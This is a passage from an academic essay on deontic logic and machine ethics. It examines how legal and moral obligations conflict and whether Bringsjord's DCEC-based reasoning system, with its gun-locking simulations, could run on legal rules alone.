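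If a stands for "the marshal makes the arrest", the legal duty to make the arrest is written L a, and the moral duty not to make it is written M¬a. As in the case of the innkeeper who has to report her guest, the two formulas are consistent until someone adds a rule that connects them.

### Exact limits

At the end of their gun paper, Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that AI could shut down a car when the driver is drunk, giving as an example a blood-alcohol concentration of 0.08, or 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. This is the legal limit in most American states, but in Utah the limit is 0.05.

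The danger rises gradually with each drink, with no sudden jump at either number. A tired adult who has just learned to drive may be unsafe at 0.04, while an experienced driver who moves her car a few metres across an empty car park at 0.08 endangers nobody. So an exact limit leaves some wrongful driving legal and makes some harmless driving an offence. Most states soften this by also making it an offence to drive while impaired, whatever the reading.

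Laws set exact limits for good reasons. Raz (1985) points out in *The Obligation to Obey* that lawmakers have to simplify, because ordinary people must be able to understand the rules and officials must be able to apply them without corruption or harassment. Someone who understands the situation will often have reason to do more than the law requires, and may occasionally have no reason to follow some detail of it.

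The legal alcohol limit for a driver is easy to encode as "reading of 0.08 or more → O¬drive", where O¬drive means a duty not to drive. A moral rule for the same driver would have to weigh the risk against her reason for making the trip, which a logic with only all-or-nothing duties can't express.

### Crossing a border

A man with a blood alcohol level of 0.06 percent drives from Nevada, where the limit is 0.08, into Utah, where it is 0.05. He starts committing an offence at the state line, although he is no more dangerous than he was a minute earlier. If his moral duty depends only on the danger, it can't have changed when his legal duty did.

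Containment can accommodate this if people have a moral duty to follow local rules. In *When in Rome*, Valentini (2016) investigates whether people have a pro tanto duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) to follow local etiquette and customary morality as well as law. The idea clearly has some merit, since a visitor to Britain morally ought to drive on the left.

Rules that coordinate behavior can vary from place to place without anybody being mistaken. Pagallo, in *Even Angels Need the Rules*, argues that even a nation of perfect moral agents would need rules to coordinate, and that some of them would have to be legal rules. The angels would all want to avoid collisions, but they would still need a rule about which side of the road to use. The duty to rescue is different, because it is hard to believe that a bystander's moral duty to pull a man out of the water depends on whether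 they are in Pennsylvania or Germany.

Pagallo also describes a difference between law and morality that concerns liability more than how anyone ought to act. Many legal systems make people pay for certain kinds of harm even when they meant well, and he expects this to apply to most producers and users of robots. An owner could therefore be liable for harm caused by a robot with flawless intentions. Under a moral theory based only on intentions, nobody would be to blame, but the law would still have to determine who pays.

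| Disagreement | Example | In symbols | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law has no rule where morality makes a demand | Rescue in Pennsylvania | ¬L h, M h | Merging the two codes under a single O |
| The law forbids something harmless | Crossing a solid line | L¬c, ¬M¬c | Containment, even for weak duties |
| The law requires a wrong | The Fugitive Slave Act | L a, M¬a | Containment, if D holds for M, and any single procedure with no way to choose |
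| The law sets an exact limit | Blood alcohol | A fixed number against a matter of degree | Containment near the limit, and any logic with only all-or-nothing duties |

### The contradiction

The marshal's case gives the best-known argument against combining containment with SDL:

1. The law requires the arrest. L a
2. Morality forbids the arrest. M¬a
3. Every legal obligation is a moral obligation. L a → M a
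4. M a (from 1 and 3)
5. ¬M¬a (from 4, by D)

Line 2 contradicts line 5. The argument uses D only for moral obligation, so it works even if legal obligations can conflict with each other.

Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up one of the premises or D. Giving up line 2 would mean that catching slaves wasn't wrong, or that Congress made it right by passing a statute. That leaves three reasonable options: denying that the Act was law, which removes line 1; dropping containment, which removes line 3; or treating M a as a pro tanto duty, for which D doesn't hold.

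### Denying that the statute is law

Gustav Radbruch offered the most famous version of the first solution. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, reports that Radbruch once believed a law could be valid however evil it was, but changed his mind after living through the Nazi regime. Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, blamed positivism for leaving German lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes.

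Radbruch didn't think that every unjust law was invalid. Any statute, he argued, is better than none in one respect, because it creates legal certainty. Certainty is itself a part of justice, since it is unjust for courts to apply a law one way today and another way tomorrow. So an unjust statute brings justice into conflict with itself, and normally the statute prevails. Radbruch made two exceptions:

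- A statute has to give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable.
- A statute isn't law at all when its makers didn't even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality in issuing it.

He admitted that nobody could draw a sharper line around the intolerable cases. He was more confident about the second exception, and used it to argue that Nazi statutes that treated human beings as subhuman were not law. The Fugitive Slave Act would presumably not count as law for the same reason. L a would then be false, and the contradiction would disappear.

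But this protects containment only from the very worst laws. Suppose a statute requires a housing officer to evict any tenant whose rent is a month late, and one such tenant is a sick man whose bank lost his payment. The statute is harsh but not intolerable, so Radbruch would still count it as law. If morality forbids the officer to evict him, the same contradiction returns.

A defender could reply that legal certainty is a moral value too, so the officer is also morally required to apply any law that isn't intolerable, and the statute then conflicts with no moral prohibition. But this reply requires a statute to stop being law at exactly the point where disobeying it becomes right. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since courts have reasons to keep recognising a statute even after a decent person has good reason to break it.

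Radbruch recognized that his view posed great dangers to legal certainty. He would have reserved the power to strike down statutes for a higher court or the legislature, rather than let every judge do so on his own initiative. A programmer who followed him would therefore wait for their decision and then delete the statute from the database, leaving the logic unchanged.

### Hart's reply and the informers

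Hart objected that Radbruch attached far too much importance to whether a rule is valid law, since people can still ask whether they ought to obey a valid law. He thought the simplest protest against a wicked law is that it is law but too evil to obey, which everyone can understand. Many people don't believe the claim that a wicked law isn't law at all, and anyone who takes that claim seriously has to settle some difficult philosophy first.

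Hart used the case of a German woman who wanted to get rid of her husband. In 1944 she reported him for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave from the army. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 prosecutors charged her under the 1871 criminal code with unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. She answered that his imprisonment had been lawful under Nazi statutes.

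On Hart's account, the court convicted her by declaring the relevant statute invalid. He thought Germany should either have let her go or have passed an openly retrospective law against what she had done. He found retrospective punishment odious, but such a law would at least have made clear to everyone that punishing her meant sacrificing an important moral principle.

Hart relied on an inaccurate report of the case. In 1960 H. O. Pappe pointed out that the court hadn't declared the statutes void, and Hart later treated the example as hypothetical.

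Even as Hart describes the case, the law didn't require the woman to do wrong, because she had no legal duty to report her husband. The judges had the legal duty, which was to apply the statute. Radbruch discusses a similar informer, a clerk named Puttfarken, who reported a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer. The merchant was condemned and executed. Radbruch thought that an informer who used a court to kill someone was guilty of murder under the old code, even if no one showed that the judges were criminals too. So a court could punish at least some informers without deciding whether wicked statutes are law.

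The marshals' case does depend on that question, and here Hart's approach is more useful to someone building a database. Deleting wicked statutes would mislead the innkeeper, just as her lawyer would mislead her by saying she had no legal duty. It is better to keep such statutes and record separately that morality forbids complying with them.

### Marking each obligation with its source

Recording legal and moral obligations separately means giving up line 3 and labeling each obligation with the code it comes from. Hart gives some support for this when he remarks that "ought" signals only that the speaker has some standard in mind, which needn't be moral. For example, a poisoner whose victim has survived might say that he ought to have given her a second dose.

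The notation O_α p, for what code α makes obligatory, can carry these labels. If d stands for "someone with a reading of 0.06 drives", these can all be true together:

O_Congress a

O_morality ¬a

O_Utah ¬d

¬O_Nevada ¬d

A single label for "law" would be too coarse, since Utah and Nevada set different blood alcohol limits for drivers. The labels also need dates, because Utah's limit was 0.08 until the end of 2018.

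Labelling each rule as legal or moral handles all four kinds of disagreement. Pennsylvania's legal permission to stand by no longer contradicts the moral duty to help, because the two come from different sources. The driver behind the van has a legal duty to wait but no moral one. A legal limit can be exact even if the moral code uses weights.

Law and morality can still be connected when they are labeled separately. The programmer has dropped a rule that applies to every law, but she can add narrower ones. For example, she could write that people morally ought to pay a tax if the law imposes it, the tax is reasonably fair, and most others are paying. This is a moral claim that someone may dispute, but she can defend it without defending the Fugitive Slave Act.

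The main drawback of labels is that they stop the machine from combining obligations from different sources. Suppose morality requires a woman to drive an injured stranger to hospital, and the law makes it obligatory that if she drives, she wears a seat belt. With a single O, axiom K implies that she ought to wear the belt, but this doesn't follow when one premise is labelled moral and the other legal. A machine planning the trip needs that conclusion before the trip starts. It can get something close by checking what the law requires given that she drives, which dyadic logic can express, but the programmer has to tell it to check. Labels also don't settle what the machine should do when the sources conflict.

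### Treating legal duties as weak moral duties

The remaining way out keeps containment and is probably closest to what Bringsjord's group has in mind. Let W p mean that there is a pro tanto moral duty to do p, and keep M for what morality requires once a person has weighed everything. Containment becomes:

L p → W p

The marshal now has some moral duty to make the arrest (W a) and a much stronger one not to (M¬a). These are consistent, provided that D doesn't apply to W. The programmer also has to restrict K for W, because the marshal's weighty moral reasons against the arrest make W¬a true as well as W a, and unrestricted K would then make everything a pro tanto duty.

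This solves the logical problem, but it requires a general moral duty to obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) distinguishes obligations *in* the law, such as the duty to pay a tax, from obligations *to* the law, such as a moral duty to obey it. Containment requires an obligation to the law that covers every obligation in it, so a single law that nobody has any moral duty to obey would make L p → W p false.

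#### The case for a duty to obey

The most appealing argument for obeying the law is about fairness. People benefit from living under law only because most others put up with its restrictions. Someone who enjoys the benefits but ignores the restrictions whenever they don't suit her is taking advantage of everyone else. The philosopher John Rawls made an argument of this sort. He later thought the duty of fairness might bind only officials, and that everyone else had a natural duty to support just institutions.

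The American philosopher M. B. E. Smith attacked both arguments, and five others, in a 1973 article. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Smith, "Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?"* summarise his replies and add some objections to them. Smith argued that fairness can't require obedience when breaking the law harms nobody. According to the notes, he seems to assume that treating people unfairly always harms them, which is doubtful. If a fishing community limits its catch and one man secretly takes a few extra fish, his neighbours may be no worse off, but he profits only because they hold back. So Smith's reply doesn't defeat the fairness argument in cases like that. It works much better for the driver behind the van, who takes nothing that depends on other drivers' restraint.

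Smith's reply to the duty to support just institutions is that most offences don't threaten any institution. John Simmons raised another objection in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). A duty to support just institutions applies to just institutions everywhere, so it doesn't explain why a Canadian should have a special duty to obey Canadian law rather than Swedish law. The American legal scholar Greenawalt considers whether the natural duty extends to unjust laws and concludes that it doesn't always override the consequences of obeying. Containment could still hold in that case, since it needs only a duty that can be outweighed.

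Raz accepts that consenting to obey a reasonably just government would create a duty to obey it, but few people have ever consented. The only time he took an oath to obey was during military service, when he would have faced a court martial for refusing. Some philosophers treat voting as consent. But according to the lecture notes, if both voting and not voting count as consent, nobody can refuse.

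Another argument is that a society does best if its members generally accept a duty to obey the law. Smith answered that ordinary decency and fear of punishment would keep most people law-abiding without it. This is his weakest reply, since tax evasion, for example, might become much more common. He also wanted people to rethink how severely the state should punish harmless offences, and lighter punishments would give them less to fear.

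#### Two tests from Smith

Smith also tried to measure the duty directly. He suggested judging how strong a duty is by asking whether breaking it is seriously wrong when nothing else is at stake, and whether breaking it makes an act that is already wrong seriously worse.

Running a stop sign on an empty road breaks the law but harms nobody, and it seems at most a very minor wrong. Murder is hardly any worse for being illegal. Smith concluded that any duty to obey the law would be so weak that people would do best to ignore it.

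This fits surprisingly well with the idea that legal obligations are the weakest moral obligations. A defender of containment could say that breaking the law always makes an act very slightly wrong, and that other reasons explain why murder is so much worse than parking on a yellow line. That would be more plausible than ranking whole laws at the bottom of a moral scale. The experiment with abandoned shopping carts also suggests that many people think less of someone for breaking the law.

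But Smith's tests can't distinguish a tiny duty from none. The slight unease someone feels at the stop sign may just come from a useful habit. The tests may also underestimate the duty in other cases. Tax evasion, for instance, seems wrong largely because the law requires the tax.

#### Raz on the limits of the duty

Raz argues that people have no general duty to obey the law, even in a just state. His argument begins with the point that a government is just partly because its laws require what people morally ought to do anyway. The better a law is in this respect, the less anyone needs a duty to obey it. Raz said he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrained from murder out of respect for the law.

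That argument isn't conclusive, as Raz recognised when he called the paradox overstated. People can have more than one duty to do the same thing. A man shouldn't need to promise his mother that he won't hit his brother, but if he makes the promise and then hits his brother, he has still broken it.

Raz's examples of laws that do change people's moral duties are stronger evidence, because the duty runs out in each of them:

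| Why the law changes a moral duty | Raz's example | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The lawmakers know more | Safety rules for dangerous tools | When the person is a greater expert than they are |
| The law can get many people to act together | A ban on barbecues in beauty spots where everybody has them | When nobody else follows the rule |
| Breaking the law would weaken a good government | Blocking the road to a nuclear power plant | When nobody finds out, or the offence affects only one private person |

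Before the barbecue ban, one person would have achieved nothing by stopping, because everyone else was doing the damage. The ban creates an expectation that others will stop, so stopping now makes a small difference and she has a duty she didn't have before. If everybody ignores the ban ten years later, it is still legally valid, but she no longer has a moral reason to follow it.

Raz concluded that the moral duty to obey varies from person to person, and that nobody's moral duty extends as far as their legal duties. Some people might have a more general duty because they identify with their community and regard its law as their own. He compared this to loyalty, which people owe their friends even though they have no duty to make friends. If the community deserves such an attitude, breaking its law for convenience would be a kind of betrayal, even when it harms nobody. But people have no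 duty to feel this way, and many don't. Whether containment holds for a person would then depend on their attitude to their community.

The biggest problem for this way out is the marshal's case, which made it necessary. As Raz notes, most political theorists accept that there is no general duty to obey the law of an unjust state. They defend the duty only for reasonably just states, and the United States in 1850, with more than three million people in slavery, is hard to count as one. So even if the usual arguments for this duty succeed, they probably don't give the marshal any moral duty to make the arrest.

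### What happens to the shared logic

All three ways out are compatible with the shared-logic claim, though they require different things of the logic.

| Way out | What happens to containment | What the logic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that wicked statutes are law | It survives the worst laws but not the merely unjust ones | No change, but someone has to judge validity first |
| Mark each obligation with its source | It no longer holds as a general rule | Labels, and separate rules to connect them |
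| Treat legal duties as pro tanto moral duties | It holds only if there is a duty to obey every law | A weak operator without D, as well as the ordinary one |

The contradiction rules out SDL with one O for both law and morality. But it arises from a claim about the moral force of law, so it doesn't show that legal and moral reasoning need different rules of inference. Labelled obligations are the safest choice for a designer, because they also handle the blocked lane and don't depend on a duty to obey the law, which Smith, Simmons and Raz give good reasons to doubt. A designer who believes in that duty can still add it as a rule, limited to the laws and people she thinks it covers.

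## Can a moral reasoning system be run on the law alone?

Bringsjord's group claims that its technology can run with legal rules as its only norms. The technology uses the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), a logic in which obligations carry no label showing which code they come from. The missing label seems harmless if every rule in the system is a legal one. Removing the moral rules is harder, because some of them serve functions that the law handles with its own rules, which a programmer has to add.

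### How the system represents an obligation

DCEC starts from the event calculus, an established way of reasoning about time. Events begin and end states of affairs, and a state lasts until some event ends it. If someone loads a gun at noon, it is still loaded at one o'clock unless something has happened to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, add operators for what agents think, say and ought to do:

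| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | Agent a perceives at time t that φ (P no longer means "permissible") |
| K(a, t, φ), B(a, t, φ) | a knows, or believes, that φ |
| D(a, t, φ), I(a, t, φ) | a desires, or intends, that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b that φ |
| C(t, φ) | φ is common knowledge |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | a ought to do χ if φ holds |

These can nest, so B(guard, t, I(man, t, φ)) means that the guard believes the man intends φ. A machine that watches for murder needs nested formulas like this.

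The obligation operator has four slots, for the agent, the time, the condition and the action. Utah's rule on drink-driving might become:

O(driver, 11 p.m., reading of 0.05 or more, ¬drive)

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that including a condition blocks the usual contradictions of standard deontic logic. But their deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) gives its operators meaning through rules of inference, not by ranking possible worlds as the dyadic logics for broken promises do.

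One of the rules turns obligations into intentions. If an agent believes that the condition holds and that it has the obligation, and it really does have the obligation, the system infers that the agent intends to comply. The rule makes sense for designing a robot, but it describes criminals poorly. In law-only mode, O stands for legal obligation, and practically every murderer knows that murder is illegal, so the system would infer that he intends not to kill. The problem is less glaring with a moral code, since some killers think they are doing nothing wrong.

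Agents can act against their own judgement, a weakness that slides by Bringsjord and Giancola define with eight conditions. One condition is that the agent's desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do. A law-only machine that monitors people would have to apply the rule about intentions to itself, not to them.

Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe owns it. An ordinary theorem prover that treated "knows" like any other predicate would swap "the owner of the knife" for "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each statement about knowledge, belief or obligation with a single opaque symbol before it calls an ordinary prover. If that prover fails, ShadowProver applies DCEC's own rules to derive more formulas and tries again.

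In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) left two proofs about this method for future work. One would show that the prover derives only what follows from the premises, and the other would show that it derives everything that does. Both properties matter for a machine that acts on what it fails to prove, as the gun-guarding system does.

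### Recording where an obligation comes from

If a programmer loads a statute and a moral code together, DCEC can't tell her which of the resulting obligations are legal. She might try putting a tag in the condition:

O(driver, 11 p.m., Legal ∧ reading of 0.05 or more, ¬drive)

Adding the tag "Legal" to a duty's condition doesn't work, because the version of DCEC in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides lets anyone replace a condition with an equivalent one. If the database lists Legal as true, "Legal and a reading of 0.05 or more" is equivalent to "a reading of 0.05 or more", so the tag makes no difference. If the database doesn't list Legal as true, the machine can never show that the condition holds, so the duty has no effect.

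A better trick is to treat the legal code as an imaginary agent with beliefs:

B(Utah, t, O(driver, t, reading of 0.05 or more, ¬drive))

In DCEC, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that people don't reason this way, but think the assumption is closer to how organisations reason. The machine could work out what Utah's code requires without concluding that anyone is really obligated to do it. This is very close to Raz's view that a statement about legal obligation describes what morality requires according to the law.

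Beliefs in DCEC carry forward in time. If Utah is modeled as an agent that believed in 2017 that the limit was 0.08, it still believes that now. A programmer could avoid this by writing start and end dates into every rule, but would also have to keep contradictory statutes apart, because an agent with contradictory beliefs would believe every statement.

The simplest solution is to add a fifth slot that labels the source. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that DCEC is easy to extend as long as each new construct comes with its own rules of inference, so the missing label is only a gap in the published notation. Even a law-only machine needs the label, because it can't apply the maxims that higher law prevails over lower and later law over earlier without a record of where and when each rule originated.

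### Choosing, formalising and installing

In Bringsjord and Giancola's four-step recipe for a moral machine, the engineer chooses theories and codes and runs them through the ethical hierarchy (EH). She formalises the result, automates it with ShadowProver and the planning program Spectra, and installs it in an "ethical operating system" (the slides' term).

Formalising statutes could be partly automated. The RAIR Lab, the group's laboratory at Rensselaer, has a parser that converts a subset of English into DCEC. A statute with several nested exceptions would be a hard test for it.

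The choosing step seems to allow a law-only machine, since the engineer can pick legal codes and no ethical ones. The gun paper also gives legal obligations a place in EH, just before ethical ones. The installation step is the difficulty, because the slides propose an "ethical substrate" between the robot's sensors and motors and its higher-level software, so that no module can act without passing an ethical check. Ideally, the substrate would also check any change to the underlying system against a set of minimal ethical conditions.

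The substrate is meant to stop anyone from removing a robot's ethical controls. According to the slides, a robot without them might carry out a "Walter-White calculation", named after the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad* who becomes a drug lord. Switching to law-only mode also removes these controls, so a substrate that worked as planned might block the switch. The group could allow the switch by making the minimal conditions purely legal, but then the substrate itself would need replacing.

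### The two gun simulations

In August 2019 a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine how AI could have stopped him. In their scenario, the AI has information that there is a rifle in his car, and it locks the rifle as soon as he tries to use it, or even position it for use, in the car park. If he then attacks people with a knife, the Texas Rangers can shoot him, because the AI that controls their guns determines that the shot would be permissible.

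They ran two simple simulations based on this story. In the lock-out simulation, the AI proves that the gunman ought not to shoot, because the shot would leave an innocent person unable to pursue any of his goals. It then looks for an exception under the doctrine of double effect, finds none, and locks the gun. In the police simulation, the AI proves that double effect permits a shot that kills the gunman and saves four officers. On an Apple laptop, ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the gunman's weapon must lock, and three seconds to prove that the police weapon must not.

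These times are impressive, but the lock-out depends on the AI's inability to prove an exception, and a search for a proof may never end. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note, no program can decide every question even in ordinary first-order logic. The designer therefore has to set a time limit. With a limit of two seconds, the AI would have stopped searching before it found the proof in the police simulation, and the officer's gun would have stayed locked.

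#### The rule about goals

The moral rule in the simulations rests on a definition of prevention. Agent x prevents y from achieving goal g by doing act a when all of these are true:

- x knows that y wants g and intends to achieve it.
- x knows that y intends an act that will achieve g unless x blocks it.
- x knows that doing a will block g.
- x does a.

The rule forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals unless double effect overrides the prohibition. This covers far too much. A woman who buys the last concert ticket, knowing that the man behind her wants it, satisfies all four clauses. Double effect is unlikely to excuse her, since it requires more good than harm, and she gains about as much as he loses.

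The rule also covers too little, because a newborn has no plans for a killer to know about. The wording about an innocent person losing the ability to pursue any goals avoids the ticket problem but still doesn't cover newborns. Texas law does cover them, because it defines murder as, among other things, intentionally or knowingly causing an individual's death. So for murder, replacing the moral rule with the statute would probably improve the machine.

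#### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, as the group states it, allows an act with good and bad effects under these conditions:

1. The act isn't forbidden.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a threshold, γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the act.

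The group hasn't formalised condition 5, which needs reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

Condition 1 of double effect creates a loop with the rule about goals. Shooting the gunman is forbidden unless double effect permits it, and double effect permits it only if it isn't forbidden, so "permitted" and "forbidden" are both consistent answers. The traditional solution is to apply condition 1 to the kind of act, before considering its effects. Texas law has no such loop because it treats justification as a defence to a charge and doesn't require the act to be innocent already.

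Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested conditions 1 to 4 on two trolley problems, each using about 40 formulas. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. To decide whether a death is a means, the program in effect removes the victim from the story and checks whether the good result still follows. Diverting the trolley saves the two people even if nobody is on the other track, so the death is a side effect. Without the pushed man, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. The program allowed diverting and rejected pushing.

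This test gives an odd result for self-defence. If we remove the gunman from the story, the four officers are safe, so his death counts as a side effect. The same is true of any lone attacker, even one the officer kills deliberately, because removing the attacker removes the danger. If the police simulation uses this test, condition 4 can never rule out killing a lone attacker.

Other designers don't have to choose double effect. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe HERA, a software library for robots that offers double effect alongside utilitarianism and a principle based on Pareto's idea of making some people better off and nobody worse off. A legal code could be another option in such a library.

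### The same car park under Texas law

To rebuild the story in law-only mode, a programmer needs more than the murder statute. The most relevant rules of Texas law are these:

- **Carrying:** Texas has no general ban on adults carrying a rifle openly. It does ban guns in places such as schools and courts, and it is an offence to display one in public in a manner calculated to alarm. In August 2019, Walmart still let customers carry guns openly where state law allowed it.
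- **Attempt:** A person commits an attempt if he specifically intends an offence and does something "amounting to more than mere preparation" that tends to bring it about but fails.
- **Defence of others:** A person may use deadly force to protect someone else if he reasonably believes that it is immediately necessary, and if the facts as he reasonably sees them would justify him in using it to protect himself.

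The group's story, its formal rule and Texas law give different answers about when the rifle should lock:

| Moment | The group's story | The rule about goals | Texas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| He drives to the shop with the rifle | No lock yet | No prohibition | Carrying it is lawful, and the drive is probably only preparation |
| He takes it out and gets into position | Lock | No prohibition yet | Attempted murder if he intends to kill and has gone beyond preparation |
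| He aims at a shopper | Already locked | No prohibition until he can fire | Clearly an offence |
| He pulls the trigger | Already locked | Lock | Murder, or attempted murder if nobody dies |

Under the formal rule, the rifle would lock later than it does in the story, because getting into position doesn't yet deprive anyone of a goal. For the rifle to lock in the car park, the group would need a moral rule about preparing to do wrong. The law already has such a rule, the offence of attempt, so law-only mode might protect the shoppers sooner than the moral code used in the simulations.

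The line between preparation and attempt is vague, though, and the offence depends on what the man intends. A hunter in the same car park who takes out his rifle to show a friend makes the same movements but commits no offence. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that a guarding AI must be able to find out what a person intends. But in 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that nobody could verify double effect for a "black box" with hidden intentions, and a stranger in a car park is nearly a black box to the AI. Courts infer intention from conduct, messages and testimony, usually months after the event.

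The law-only machine also needs a reason to lock the rifle. The statutes forbid the man to kill people but don't require his rifle to stop him, and, as the rescue cases showed, the law often leaves bystanders free to do nothing. In the simulations, the AI proves an obligation about the human, O(man, ¬shoot), and the program then blocks the act. That last step comes from the designers, not from the moral code or any statute. A machine with only legal norms could correctly conclude that the man is about to commit murder and still leave the rifle unlocked.

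The instruction "block whatever the law forbids" is too broad for an AI system. A teacher who has illegally brought a pistol into a school might need it to stop an attacker. Texas's necessity defence could cover her possession of the gun. To apply it, the machine would have to judge whether the urgency of avoiding the harm clearly outweighs, by ordinary standards of reasonableness, the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

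### Reasonable belief and intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that the doctrine of double effect fits the law well, writing that criminality requires malicious intentions and that the doctrine plays a central role in many legal systems. The claim about criminality is too strong, since Texas, for example, has an offence of criminally negligent homicide. They add in a footnote that negligence may involve something like a milder form of intention.

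There is a bigger difference in how the two treat defensive killing. Texas law asks what the defender reasonably believed, while double effect asks what he intended. In their 2019 paper, Govindarajulu and colleagues revised the doctrine to cover self-sacrifice, and in that version it also matters whether the agent believes the act is permissible and does more good than harm. But the belief doesn't have to be reasonable. Suppose that the other conditions are met:

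| An officer shoots a man who... | Texas law | Double effect (gun paper) | Double effect (2019 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is about to fire, and the officer also wants him dead | Justified | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| has a realistic toy gun, which the officer reasonably takes for a real one | Justified | Not permitted | Permitted |
| has a phone, which the officer foolishly takes for a gun | Not justified | Not permitted | Permitted |
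| is about to fire, though the officer is acting on a baseless hunch | Not justified | Permitted | Permitted |

Wanting the attacker dead doesn't rule out the legal defence, because Texas law defines deadly force to include force intended to kill. In the toy gun case, the gun paper's version forbids the shot because the net benefit is negative, regardless of what the officer thought.

Counting lives causes another mismatch. Bringsjord and Giancola's slides describe the original problem of double effect as whether a person may kill attackers, perhaps many, to defend her own life. The trolley simulations count each death as −1, so a woman who kills two attackers to save herself does more harm than good, and condition 2 forbids it. Texas law would let her defend herself against both. The group could give attackers' lives less weight, but that would be a substantial moral decision, and they would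 need to justify the weights.

To run the system on the law alone, a programmer therefore has to replace double effect with the legal defences, which give different answers. She can't keep double effect and just delete everything else that looks moral.

### What happens when the moral rules come out

Removing rules has different effects in different logics. Suppose the inn's booking software has these three rules, and all of their conditions hold:

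r1 (law): the guest belongs to the persecuted religion → O report

r2 (moral): reporting would endanger the guest → O ¬report

r3 (moral): the guest is ill → O fetch a doctor

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, so if a set of premises Γ proves p, then Γ together with any further premises Δ still proves it:

if Γ ⊢ p, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ p

It follows that removing premises never adds a conclusion. In a defeasible logic, the programmer can also write r2 > r1, so that the duty to protect the guest defeats the duty to report him. The results are then:

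| Logic | All three rules | Only r1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, without D | O report, O ¬report, O fetch a doctor | O report |
| Defeasible, with r2 > r1 | O ¬report, O fetch a doctor | O report |

In the monotonic logic, "O report" already followed from the full set of rules, so deleting r2 and r3 only shortens the list of conclusions. (With D, the full set would be contradictory and would prove everything, but removing rules still couldn't add a conclusion.) In the defeasible logic, "O report" follows only after r2 and r3 are deleted. Software that previously refused to give the police the guest's name would now send it, although nobody has added a rule.

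This result is correct, since the innkeeper did have a legal duty to report, which the moral rule had suppressed. But deleting a moral rule can also revive an obligation that the law doesn't impose. In the police simulation, double effect defeats the ban on killing, and nobody encoded the corresponding legal exception. If a programmer deletes double effect as a moral rule and keeps the ban as a legal one, the officer's gun locks, even though Texas law would allow the shot.

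Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that provability in DCEC is non-monotonic because of the event calculus. Double effect is another source of non-monotonicity, because an act passes their test for condition 1 if the system can't prove it forbidden. Suppose a moral rule forbids firing through a wall when children may be behind it, and no statute in the database does. Deleting the rule removes the proof that the shot is forbidden, so the shot passes condition 1. A machine that kept double effect but lost this rule might unlock a gun that it previously kept locked.

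A proof that the group's logic is a conservative extension of an ordinary deontic logic would support its claim more than any other theorem, but it wouldn't reveal any of this, because it would concern the rules of inference and here the programmer has changed the premises. To find the effects of the change, she would have to compare the machine's conclusions before and after it and ask a lawyer about every new one.

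Using a monotonic logic would avoid revivals but lose the convenient treatment of exceptions that makes defeasible rules suitable for law. *Rightful Machines* recommends non-monotonic deontic logics for conflicts of obligation, on the ground that they can keep a system of legal duties consistent.

### When the law asks a moral question

A machine given a complete set of legal rules may still have to make moral judgements, because some of the rules require them. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart wrote that general words have an *open texture*. They have clear cases, but also borderline ones that the rule doesn't settle, where a judge has to choose. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a toy electric one. Hart thought borderline cases were unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they want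 in the ones they didn't foresee.

Open texture doesn't always involve morality. "More than mere preparation" is vague, but a court could draw the line at loading the gun or at leaving the car without making much of a moral judgement. "Reasonable" does call for a moral judgement. The Texas Penal Code defines a reasonable belief as one that an ordinary and prudent person would hold in the same circumstances, and a prudent person is someone who takes the care he should. A programmer couldn't settle how much care that is by surveying what most people would believe. If most people in a town wrongly assumed that young men of one race were armed, the survey would make that prejudice reasonable.

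American courts can refuse to enforce a contract for the sale of goods if it is "unconscionable", an openly moral term. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a shop in Washington, D.C., sold goods on credit under a clause that kept a balance owing on every item until the customer had paid for all of them. When Ora Lee Williams fell behind after buying a stereo, the shop tried to repossess things she had bought years earlier. The appeal court held that a contract could be unconscionable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide. A programmer can encode this test, but much of the judgement lies in deciding whether a choice was meaningful and whether the terms were unreasonable.

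#### The murderer's inheritance

Sometimes a court relies on a moral principle that the statute doesn't mention. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and might have changed his will. New York's statute on wills had no exception for murderers. A law-only machine with that statute in its database would have concluded:

valid will → O transfer the estate to Elmer

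The majority of New York's highest court decided otherwise, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Judge Gray dissented because the legislature had fixed how a will could be altered or revoked, and the machine would have reached the same result as he did.

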